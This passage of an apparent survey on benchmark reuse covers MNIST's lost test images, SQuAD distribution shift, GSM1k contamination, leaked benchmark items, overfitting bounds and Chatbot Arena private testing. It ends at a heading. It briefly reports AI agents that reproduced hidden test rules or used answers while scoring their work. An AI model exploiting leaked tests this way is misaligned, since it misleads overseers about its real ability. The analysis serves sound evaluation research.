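MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, had an extra test set of this kind by accident. Its creators assembled 60,000 test images in 1994 but released only 10,000, possibly because the computers of the time were slow to handle the full set. Researchers compared classifiers on those 10,000 images for more than twenty years, and the other 50,000 were lost. Question answering and school arithmetic had no leftover test data, so researchers had to collect new questions.

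### MNIST: 50,000 lost images

In *Cold Case* (2019), Yadav and Bottou recovered the missing images. The digits came from a larger collection by the US standards agency, NIST, and that collection is still available. A short description from 1994 explains which digits went into each part of MNIST but is vague about how the creators cropped, shrank and centred them. Yadav and Bottou wrote a program to repeat those steps, compared its output with the published training images, and adjusted it until the two closely matched. In a typical image, no pixel differed by more than one shade of grey out of 255. They then ran the program on the digits from the original test set.

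The first 10,000 reconstructed images correspond to the official test images and can be checked against them. LeNet-5, an early neural network, misclassified 0.82% of the official images and 0.81% of the reconstructed versions, so flaws in the reconstruction hardly affect the scores.

The lost digits are closer to a fresh sample than ImageNetV2, whose images were harder because the workers' judgements were noisy. No one had to make new judgements about the digits, because MNIST's creators had already chosen them for the same test set.

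Even so, the official 10,000 are not a plain random draw from the 60,000. Half come from high school students, and the creators seem to have picked these at random. The other half come from Census Bureau employees, who wrote more neatly. The creators took the employees' digits in the order they appeared in the collection, so only 48 people wrote that half. The lost images have a similar mix of students and employees, but almost all the employees are different people from those 48. If they wrote a little less neatly than the 48, error rates would rise without any overfitting.

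The table shows the results for ten models trained on MNIST. The four TFKR models come from a public MNIST challenge.

| Model | Error on official 10,000 | Error on lost 50,000 | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| TFKR-b | 0.86% | 0.97% | 0.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
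| TFKR-d | 0.58% | 0.69% | 0.11 |
| TFKR-c | 0.46% | 0.56% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| TFKR-a | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |

All ten models had higher error rates on the lost images, but by less than half a percentage point. Each increase is about one to three times its standard error. Since models tend to share mistakes, the ten increases are much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

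Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people had feared. There is stronger evidence that the effect is small than that it exists. The nearest-neighbour method gives researchers little to tune, because it labels a digit by a vote among the three most similar training images. Its error rate still rose by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5's, so chance or the change of writers probably explains part of the increase in all the models.

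Reuse had even less influence on the choice of model. Only two pairs of adjacent models in the table swap places on the lost images, LeNet-5 with TFKR-b and ResNet-18 with VGG-11. The best settings for the nearest-neighbour method and the support vector machine were the same on both sets. For the perceptron, the best size was 700 hidden units on the official images and 1,100 on the lost ones, but networks with 300 to 1,100 units did not differ significantly.

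Yadav and Bottou attribute this stability to researchers comparing models on the same images. Suppose classifier A gets 200 of the 10,000 images wrong and classifier B gets 170 wrong. A alone misreads 40 images, B alone misreads 10, and both misread the other 160. Only the 50 images that one classifier alone misreads help decide which is better. If A and B were equally good, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √50, or 7. The actual difference is 30, more than four times as large.

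A researcher could plan about 4,500 comparisons as clear as this one and have 95% confidence in all of them together. A's own error rate becomes uncertain much sooner. After 50 experiments, its confidence interval is already 2% ± 0.5%, which includes B's 1.7%.

### SQuAD: new passages from old and new sources

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. Each question is about a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a stretch of text in that passage. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers upload their programs to a platform called CodaLab and never see the test questions.

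Under this arrangement, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) could run over 100 submitted models, unchanged, on four new test sets for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They took passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, the discussion site Reddit, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. For Wikipedia, they drew 48 unused articles from the list SQuAD's creators had used, in versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. They matched the original passage lengths, then hired online workers to write the questions and answers, with the original instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation.

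To compare the models with people, team members also answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500 training questions.

| Source of new passages | Questions | Average drop for models (F1) | Drop for humans (F1) | Slope of new scores against old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
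| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

#### The same source

Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting on SQuAD, despite years of competition. On new Wikipedia passages, models lost 1.5 points on average, and 95% of scores changed by no more than 2.7 points.

The slope of 0.92 is below 1, so better models lost slightly more. XLNet, the best model, lost 2.7 points, while AllenNLP BiDAF, a much weaker one, lost 0.7. Adaptation could explain this difference, but the human score also fell by 2.7 points, and the people who took the test had not spent years adapting to it. A likelier explanation is that the new reference answers are slightly less consistent, which lowers the highest score anyone can reach.

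The 1.5-point drop is also less certain than it seems. Miller and colleagues give an average margin of error of ±0.6 points for each model's new score, but the true margin is probably wider because the new set covers only 48 articles and questions about the same article resemble each other.

SQuAD's development set, a public validation set with answers, provides a second test of reuse. Developers have used it heavily, but models' scores on it closely match their scores on the hidden test set, except for three models whose developers had trained on the development set. Using the development set to choose models caused little visible overfitting.

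#### New sources

The models did much worse on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. BERT-Large, one of the strongest, scored 92.7 on the old test, 90.8 on new Wikipedia passages and 80.8 on Amazon reviews. The average model scored about 16 points lower on Amazon reviews than on the new Wikipedia passages, while the human score barely changed, from 92.4 to 92.1.

The human scores rule out the simplest explanation, that the Amazon questions have unclear or wrong answers. Miller and colleagues also looked at the type of answer, the sentence structure and the reasoning each question required. None explained more than a small part of the drop. Some models trained on several question-answering datasets did better on Reddit and Amazon, but many gained little, and all remained well below the human scores.

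Progress on SQuAD still carried over to the new sources, where all three slopes were above 1. XLNet was an exception on the New York Times passages, losing nearly 10 points, much more than similar models. A model's ranking on one source is therefore a good guide to its ranking on another, but a poor guide to its score there.

### GSM8K: a matched set of arithmetic problems

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Its 1,319 test problems and their answers are public, so the internet text used to train language models may include them. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems that they built at the data company Scale AI.

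People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the writers' answers, and the team discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

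They checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that the new set is no harder.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 scored about the same on both sets.

The third check is weak. The largest version of GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference in difficulty.

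#### The scores in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, all since overtaken by newer ones. They used a standard prompt with five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, then repeated the test with examples from elsewhere and a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
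| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" concludes that some families, especially Phi and Mistral, were systematically overfitted, while the leading models showed little sign of it. Even the overfitted models could solve many new problems. Phi-2 got about half of GSM1k right, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size.

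With about 1,200 problems in each set, the difference between two scores near 75% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they match a one-tailed test, which makes the drops look more significant. By the usual two-tailed standard, the scores of 17 of the 63 models dropped significantly with the first prompt, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

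Only five of those 17 also dropped significantly with the second prompt: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Command, Phi-1.5 and Xwin-Math-13B. Most of the drops in the Mistral family became small enough that they could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say the pattern across families was similar with both prompts, but the evidence against individual models is much less consistent than it appeared from the first set of scores.

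The method of marking also affected the scores. The study used a program that took the last number in each reply as the answer, and it rejected many correct answers because their format was unexpected. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people picked out the answers, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on GSM1k, 13 points more than in the paper. Marking affects both test sets, so it need not change the drop between them. Zhang and colleagues found no major change when they checked a subset of models by hand. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025, when the top score was 96.6%.

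In a small rerun from January 2026, *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models (2026)* reports that the SDAR-Chat models, which fill in blocks of text instead of writing one word at a time, scored 2–7% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. These general-purpose models had sometimes beaten the researchers' own specialised ones on GSM8K, which is why the researchers ran the test. This gave them an interest in finding inflated scores, although the result resembles those from 2024.

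Later reruns of GSM1k will be harder to interpret because new models may have trained on it, which would hide a drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, and it is now on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face.

### Contamination or adaptive reuse?

A drop from GSM8K to GSM1k has more possible causes than a drop on SQuAD's new Wikipedia passages. Developers could not train on SQuAD's hidden test questions, which protected the test set from contamination. They could still use the scores to choose between models, so adaptive overfitting remained possible. GSM8K's test set was public, so contamination and adaptive overfitting were both possible.

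Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by measuring the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test problems. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that gave the test problems a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was weak. Zhang and colleagues report it as r² = 0.36 in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they describe 0.36 as the rank correlation itself. The second reading fits the reported p-value of 0.03 better, and would mean that the probabilities explain only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of the drops.

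Several models did not fit the pattern:

- Mixtral 8x22B gave the test problems the lowest probability of any model, and its Instruct version gave them the highest. Their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
- Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training method passed on information about the solutions.
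- The Llemma models gave the problems a high probability but showed little drop. Their public training data contained a few GSM8K examples.

Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that contamination is the full explanation. Developers may also have trained on problems written to resemble GSM8K, or saved many versions of a model during training and released the one with the best benchmark score. Choosing a version by its benchmark score is adaptive reuse, which a hidden test set would not have stopped.

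The leading models may have been contaminated even though their scores did not drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think a capable enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones.

Scores could also drop because the two sets are poorly matched. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that GSM1k might be harder in a way its makers did not measure, or that models might have learned GSM8K's style. It suggests testing whether surface features alone can distinguish the two sets, since a result near chance would support the claim that they match. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise concludes that the drops do not separate contamination from other explanations. But a difference in difficulty would have affected the leading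 models too, unless the problems were too easy for them, so it cannot easily explain why models with similar GSM8K scores had such different drops.

### Test questions that models can recite

A model provides more direct evidence when it writes out a test question without being shown it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (preprint, November 2026) reports searching for such cases in four base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

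The test starts with an ordinary prompt containing a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark. After answering, a base model often continues with more questions in the same format. The researchers removed the usual stopping rules, let the models keep writing, and compared the output with the rest of the benchmark's test set, ignoring the question and examples in the prompt.

A test item counted as leaked only if the model exactly reproduced the whole question, any accompanying options or passage, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example".

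The researchers tested 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of leaked items in six of them and each model's average score on all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
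| MMLU (general knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 78.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5% | 78.6% | 75.0% | 68.6% |

These rates are strong evidence that ERNIE's training data contained several of the test sets, since a model is very unlikely to produce hundreds of exact questions and answers it hasn't trained on. Low rates are less informative because, as the preprint notes, a model may have trained on a test item without reproducing it in this test.

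Matches can also occur without leakage. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence in the prompt can guess the other, and each of the four models reproduced 13–14% of the items. The preprint does not treat these matches as evidence of leakage, but it still counts them as wrong in its adjusted averages, which accounts for about a third of the drop in score for DeepSeek and Hy3.

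#### Do the leaks change the ranking?

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked items are marked wrong. The preprint calls this adjusted result the Anti-Hack score. It shows how much of a score does not depend on leaked items, but it underestimates ability because the model might have solved many of those items anyway. On HumanEval, 96.3% of the items leaked, so a model with ERNIE's training data could score at most 3.7%, even if it could solve every problem without having seen it.

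Another approach is to leave the leaked items out, which means dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of items that did not leak. The results for ERNIE are very different:

| Benchmark | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |
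| Average of 20 benchmarks | 85.2% | 68.6% | 84% |

By this calculation ERNIE stays first, about four points ahead of the next model. Its fall to last place therefore comes from giving no credit for leaked items, and does not show that it is the weakest of the four.

The calculation also doesn't rule out that leaked questions raised ERNIE's scores. Some of the remaining items were probably in its training data too, and the leaked items may differ in difficulty from the others. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked items right and 50% of the rest, and the latter figure is close to the other three models' overall scores. Memorization probably helped a lot on that test. It could help much less on OpenBookQA, where the other models scored 88–96% with no detected leaks. A fair ranking would need new questions, as in GSM1k.

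#### Hidden tests for AI agents

The preprint also reports signs of leakage in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Terminal-Bench gives an agent written instructions and checks its work with tests the agent cannot see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions do not mention them.

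During ordinary work, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated a hidden rule of this kind in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so in one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66 tasks. These totals are less certain than the exact matches in base models, because another language model judged which statements counted and some rules may be guessable from the task. Still, guessing alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two versions. A test hidden from an agent while it works can still end up in the training data of later models.

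## Why ordinary reuse did little harm: four explanations

Years of reuse seem to have inflated scores on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SQuAD by far less than worst-case theory allows. Part of the reason may be that researchers behave like the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt suggest. Four other explanations concern the similarity of the models, the number of classes, the researchers' memory and the simplicity of successful methods. These four are compatible, and Mania, Miller and colleagues think the full explanation probably combines several of them (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019).

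### Similar models

Suppose 50 models each have an expected accuracy of 80%, and a host scores them on 100 items. If the models make mistakes independently, each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best score is about 9 points too high on average.

Now suppose that every model gets the same 70% of items right because they are easy, gets the same 10% wrong because they are hard, and has an even chance on each of the rest. The expected accuracy is still 80%, but the scores can differ only on about 20 items. The best of the 50 scores is now only about 5 points too high, as it would be for the best of about six independent models. A test set with unusually many easy items would still raise all 50 scores, but it would not favour any one model.

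Mania and colleagues measured how often two models are both right or both wrong on the same item. In the example, this happens 90% of the time, compared with 68% if the models' errors were independent. Across all pairs of 66 ImageNet models, the average was 85%, compared with 62% under independence. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

The ordinary union bound does not account for this agreement between models. Mania and colleagues tighten the bound by grouping similar models. They count each group's representative in full and add a smaller correction for the other members, whose scores tend to be off in the same direction as the representative's.

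For 50,000 images and models with 75.6% accuracy, the ordinary bound allows 257,397 models fixed in advance, with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of its expected value. If the models agree on 85% of the images, the limit rises about fourfold, to roughly a million. If every model got the same set of images right and the models erred independently on the rest, the limit would be about 100 million. Real ImageNet models also share mistakes on the harder images, and Mania and colleagues think this probably allows even more reuse, but they did not prove it.

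These limits apply to models fixed in advance. If a team adapts its entries to exact scores on 50,000 images, its third entry could be any of up to 2.5 billion models, depending on its first two scores, so even a limit of 100 million models is too low by the third entry. If the team reacts only to whether its score improved, the same limit covers 26 entries.

Mania and colleagues also prove an adaptive version. If all possible entries fall into few enough groups of similar models, the test set needs to grow only with √k for k entries, as it does when the host adds noise. But this condition also covers models the team never built, so the similarity of published models does not establish it.

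The closest evidence comes from an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, in which earlier results guided later choices. Its 20 highest-scoring designs had an average accuracy of 96.9% and agreed on 97.6% of the images. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about 94%. With this much similarity, the pairwise bound allows 12 times as many models as the ordinary bound does. The explanation fails when entrants make unrelated mistakes, because the pairwise bound then allows no more models than the ordinary one. Mania and colleagues leave open whether models are as similar outside image classification.

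### Many classes

Suppose an entrant who knows nothing about 50,000 test images labels them all as class A. The entrant keeps that answer if it scores at least as well as guessing, and otherwise switches every label to class B. On average, this gets about 89 more images right than guessing would if there are two equally common classes, but about three more if there are 1,000.

The difference comes from chance variation in the number of test images per class, which has a standard deviation of about 112 when there are two classes but only 7 when there are 1,000. A low score for A implies that B is common if there are only two classes, but implies almost nothing about B if there are 1,000.

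Feldman and colleagues proved a general limit for entrants with no prior knowledge of the labels. With k scores, m classes and n test items, the most they can inflate a score is about the larger of

√(k/(mn)) and k/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For 1,000 scores and 50,000 items, that is about 10 points with two classes and 2 points with 1,000.

Their efficient attack fell short of this limit, so it was unclear whether the number of scores an attacker needs grows in proportion to m or to m². *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) settled the question with an efficient attack that reaches the limit up to logarithmic factors. For small k, the attack divides the items into about k groups and applies the guessing game above to each one. The number of scores needed therefore grows in proportion to m, so having many classes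 protects a benchmark less than the weaker attack suggested.

The protection shrinks further when entrants can rule out most of the labels. Feldman and colleagues showed this on ImageNet, starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy and simulating attacks with 5,200 queries:

| Attack | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Use the model's confidence in each label | 0.42 points |
| Also restrict the attack to the 10,000 least certain images | 1.44 points |
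| Also choose only between the model's top two labels | 3.0 points |

A 3.0-point gain on 50,000 images is 1,500 images, or 15% of the 10,000 attacked. The formula is therefore more realistic if m stands for the number of plausible labels per item and n for the number of uncertain items. ImageNet can then be close to a two-class problem for an entrant with a good model. Feldman and colleagues add that such attacks are sophisticated enough that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry one out by accident.

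Having many classes may have limited overfitting on ImageNet, but it cannot be the main reason for the Kaggle results. Most of the 40 Kaggle contests scored by AUC, a measure for two-class problems, showed little sign of overfitting.

### Analysts with limited memory

The worst-case results allow an analyst to use every past score in every later choice. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) instead gives the analyst an internal state, such as a running impression of what works, and restricts how scores can change that state.

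Zrnic and Hardt's progressive analyst gives older scores less weight. If the weight of each past score halves every round and the analyst ignores differences smaller than 0.01, their formula implies that only the last nine scores can affect the next model. With 10,000 test items, there are then at most 10,001⁹ possible next models in any round, however long the contest lasts. A union bound over 1,000 rounds limits the error to about 7 percentage points, compared with 68 for an analyst who can use every score.

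The bound rises quickly as memory improves:

| Weight kept each round | Past scores that still matter | Error bound, 1,000 rounds and 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 7 points |
| 90% | 67 | 18 points |
| 99% | 918 | 65 points |

Zrnic and Hardt's conservative analyst relies mainly on early results and gives less and less weight to new ones. If the influence of each new score halves every round, scores after about the seventh make no difference at the same precision. Their guarantee for this analyst assumes that the host adds noise to the scores, which ordinary leaderboards don't do.

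In both cases, if the rate of forgetting or settling is fixed, the error grows only slowly with the number of rounds. Some standard algorithms behave in these ways. For example, gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, counts as a conservative analyst if its steps shrink over time. Zrnic and Hardt also point to the human tendencies to favour recent evidence and to stick with first impressions, but they have no data on how developers use leaderboard scores.

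In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) call the idea that researchers have short memories "ultimately untestable". That claim is too strong for AI agents, since an experimenter can erase an agent's memory and see what changes. The explanation remains a plausible guess for human researchers.

The guarantee also requires more than forgetting old scores. Zrnic and Hardt prove that an analyst who sees only the last few entries and their scores can still overfit as much as one who sees the whole history, for example by storing that history in the entries themselves. Similarly, code copied from last year's best model still reflects choices based on that year's scores, even though the developer may not remember them. The guarantee also fails if the analyst's state can have unlimited precision, because tiny differences in the state can then preserve old scores.

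### Short descriptions

If b bits are enough to describe a model, there are at most 2ᵇ models it could be, and a union bound can cover them all. This bound can be useful even for neural networks with millions of parameters, because the description can be just the training recipe, which is all another researcher needs to rebuild the model.

The length of a recipe depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and knows everything people had discovered by then but nothing since. For ImageNet, "Train with momentum 0.9" needs no further explanation because momentum is older than the dataset. Batch normalization is newer and may have become popular because it raised scores on common test sets, so it has to be explained in the recipe.

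Since the referee knows nothing about the test set, we can treat it as if it were drawn after the referee read the recipe. The random numbers used to start training add no bits to the recipe if it works for most of them. A team that kept the luckiest of 30 random starts would have to specify which one, which would add about 5 bits.

#### The bound for ResNet-152

Let p̂ be the measured error, b the length of the recipe in bits, n the number of test items and C the maximum recipe length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is no more than the value of p that solves

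p = p̂ + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (b + log₂(C/δ)) / n).

Arora and Zhang describe the image classifier ResNet-152 in 426 bits. Its top-5 error on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images is 4.49%, and they set C to 5,000 and δ to 0.05. The calculation goes as follows:

1. log₂(5,000/0.05) is 16.6, so the last bracket is 442.6.
2. Multiplying by 2 ln 2 and dividing by 50,000 gives 0.01227.
3. Starting with p = 50%, the right-hand side is 4.49% + √(0.01227 × 0.25), or 10.0%.
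4. Putting 10.0% back in for p gives 7.8%, and further repetition settles at 7.39%.

The true error is therefore at most 7.39%, so reuse and chance together made the measured error at most 2.9 points too low.

The figure of 426 bits depends on the referee knowing AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its creators developed it on the 2010 data, so Arora and Zhang argue that its design may be independent of the 2012 test set. If the referee doesn't know AlexNet, the recipe takes 729 bits and the limit is 8.49%. If the English text is also encoded less efficiently, the recipe takes 1,032 bits and the limit is 9.49%.

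Even under this last limit, inflation is at most 5.0 points, while the average top-5 accuracy of the models in Recht and colleagues' study fell by 8.2 points on the main version of ImageNetV2. If ResNet-152 is typical, adaptation can't explain the whole drop, which is consistent with the evidence that the new images were harder.

The weakness of this approach is that researchers have to judge what an imaginary referee would understand, and the bound is too low if they leave out something the referee would need. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the idea with AI research agents and found that short prompts could largely reproduce honest gains, but not gains from deliberately exploiting the validation data.

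Gains that depend on particular test items need a long description. In the boosting attack, the recipe needs one bit per submission to record whether each random list scored above or below half. For 100 submissions on 100 labels, a simple version of the bound allows about 60 points of inflation, well above the 29 that the attack achieves.

### Do the explanations hold in a safety contest?

In a hypothetical contest, entrants must classify each of 100 test models as clean or as containing a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. In the table, "calculated" means the answer comes from putting contest-sized numbers into a published bound, and "inferred" means none of the works discussed here tested it.

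| Explanation | Two classes | 100 test items | Unusual methods | Hostile entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | Probably holds (inferred) | Helps little (calculated) | Weaker (inferred) | Fails (inferred from the boosting attack) |
| Many classes | No protection (proved) | Weaker (calculated) | Unaffected (inferred) | Partly holds (tested on ImageNet) |
| Limited memory | Unaffected (proved) | Bound too loose (calculated) | Unknown | Fails (inferred) |
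| Short descriptions | Unaffected (proved) | Bound too loose (calculated) | Weaker (inferred) | Fails (tested with AI agents) |

#### Few test items

A small test set is the most general problem. With 100 items, the ordinary bound for 1,000 models fixed in advance is 23 points. If similarity between the models reduced their effective number fourfold, as on ImageNet, the bound would still be about 21.5 points. For the forgetful analyst, whose choices depend only on the last nine scores, the bound over 1,000 rounds is 51 points.

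The description-length bound also becomes weaker as the test set shrinks. With a measured error of 4.49% and a 426-bit description, the upper limit on the true error is 7.39% for 50,000 items, 12.8% for 10,000 and 43% for 1,000. To guarantee that no score on 100 items is more than 20 points too high, a host could allow only about seven bits of description, which is less than one word at Arora and Zhang's rate of ten bits per word.

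When the guarantee is loose, a host cannot use these explanations to rule out a large error. But entrants won't necessarily overfit. Some small Kaggle contests had no large gap between public and private scores.

#### Unusual methods

Entries that use very different methods to find trojans may make less similar mistakes than image classifiers do. But many entrants may start from the same example code, which would make their mistakes more similar. A host could easily measure this similarity, since it has every entry's answers and the correct labels.

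Methods newer than the test set take longer to describe because the referee doesn't know them. For ImageNet, that includes years of research. A new contest has an advantage because the referee for a test set made last month knows almost every published method. An entrant who uses one of those methods with a few changed settings would need only a short description.

#### Hostile entrants

Similarity, limited memory and short descriptions do not protect against the boosting attack, because its random lists agree on only half of the items, it uses every past score, and its description grows with each submission. Having more classes limits even a hostile entrant, but a two-class contest gets the least of this protection. Allouah and Duchi point out that high commercial stakes already give language model developers an incentive to game evaluations, so a host cannot assume that entrants will behave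 like the researchers who used ImageNet.

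## Selection among many candidates: Chatbot Arena and AI research agents

In the studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, people built the models by hand, which limited how many each team could try. In two newer settings, one developer can choose among far more candidates. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, large companies tested many unreleased variants and published the score of only one. On Kaggle-style tasks, AI agents now write and score candidate models for days without a person choosing between them.

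The best score in a large group is usually partly luck, but luck explains only some of the inflation in these settings. Some developers could train on data that closely resembled the test, and some agents used the answers.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has no fixed test set. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The operators turn these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

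πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The operators estimate the models' strengths from the votes and convert them to a logarithmic scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 20-point lead should win about 53%.

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by comparing models through common opponents. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it rates A above C even if the two were never paired. The method requires voters' prompts to stay much the same over time.

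### Private testing before release

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the operators let certain companies test several unreleased variants at once under disguised names, without having to publish the results. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

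Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Cohere also submitted four private variants for the study's experiments.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants raises a company's score in two ways. The chosen variant may be one that voters actually prefer, and it may also have had a lucky run of votes. Only the luck makes the score a misleading estimate of how the released model will do.

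The size of the second effect depends on the sampling error. Singh and colleagues' scores for a small Cohere model had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with this much sampling error, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually reduce this overestimate, and a public score based only on new votes would not contain it.

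Singh and colleagues tested the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052. Chance alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but it was enough to put four other models between the two copies in the ranking.

They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in internal tests. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so they probably did differ in quality.

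The study's simulated estimate of the benefit is harder to use because the paper gives two conflicting figures. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20, although testing more variants should produce a larger gain. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Two randomly chosen variants would then differ by an average of 73 points under the first figure or 30 under the second. The 38-point gap between the two larger Cohere models is closer to 30, but one pair is very little evidence.

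Even the part of the gain that reflects real quality can distort the ranking if only some companies are allowed to test privately. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly weaker on average. The weaker family came out ahead when its developer could choose among several variants and the other developer could submit only one. They recommend that the operators publish every score, including scores for private variants, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time.

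### The operators' reply

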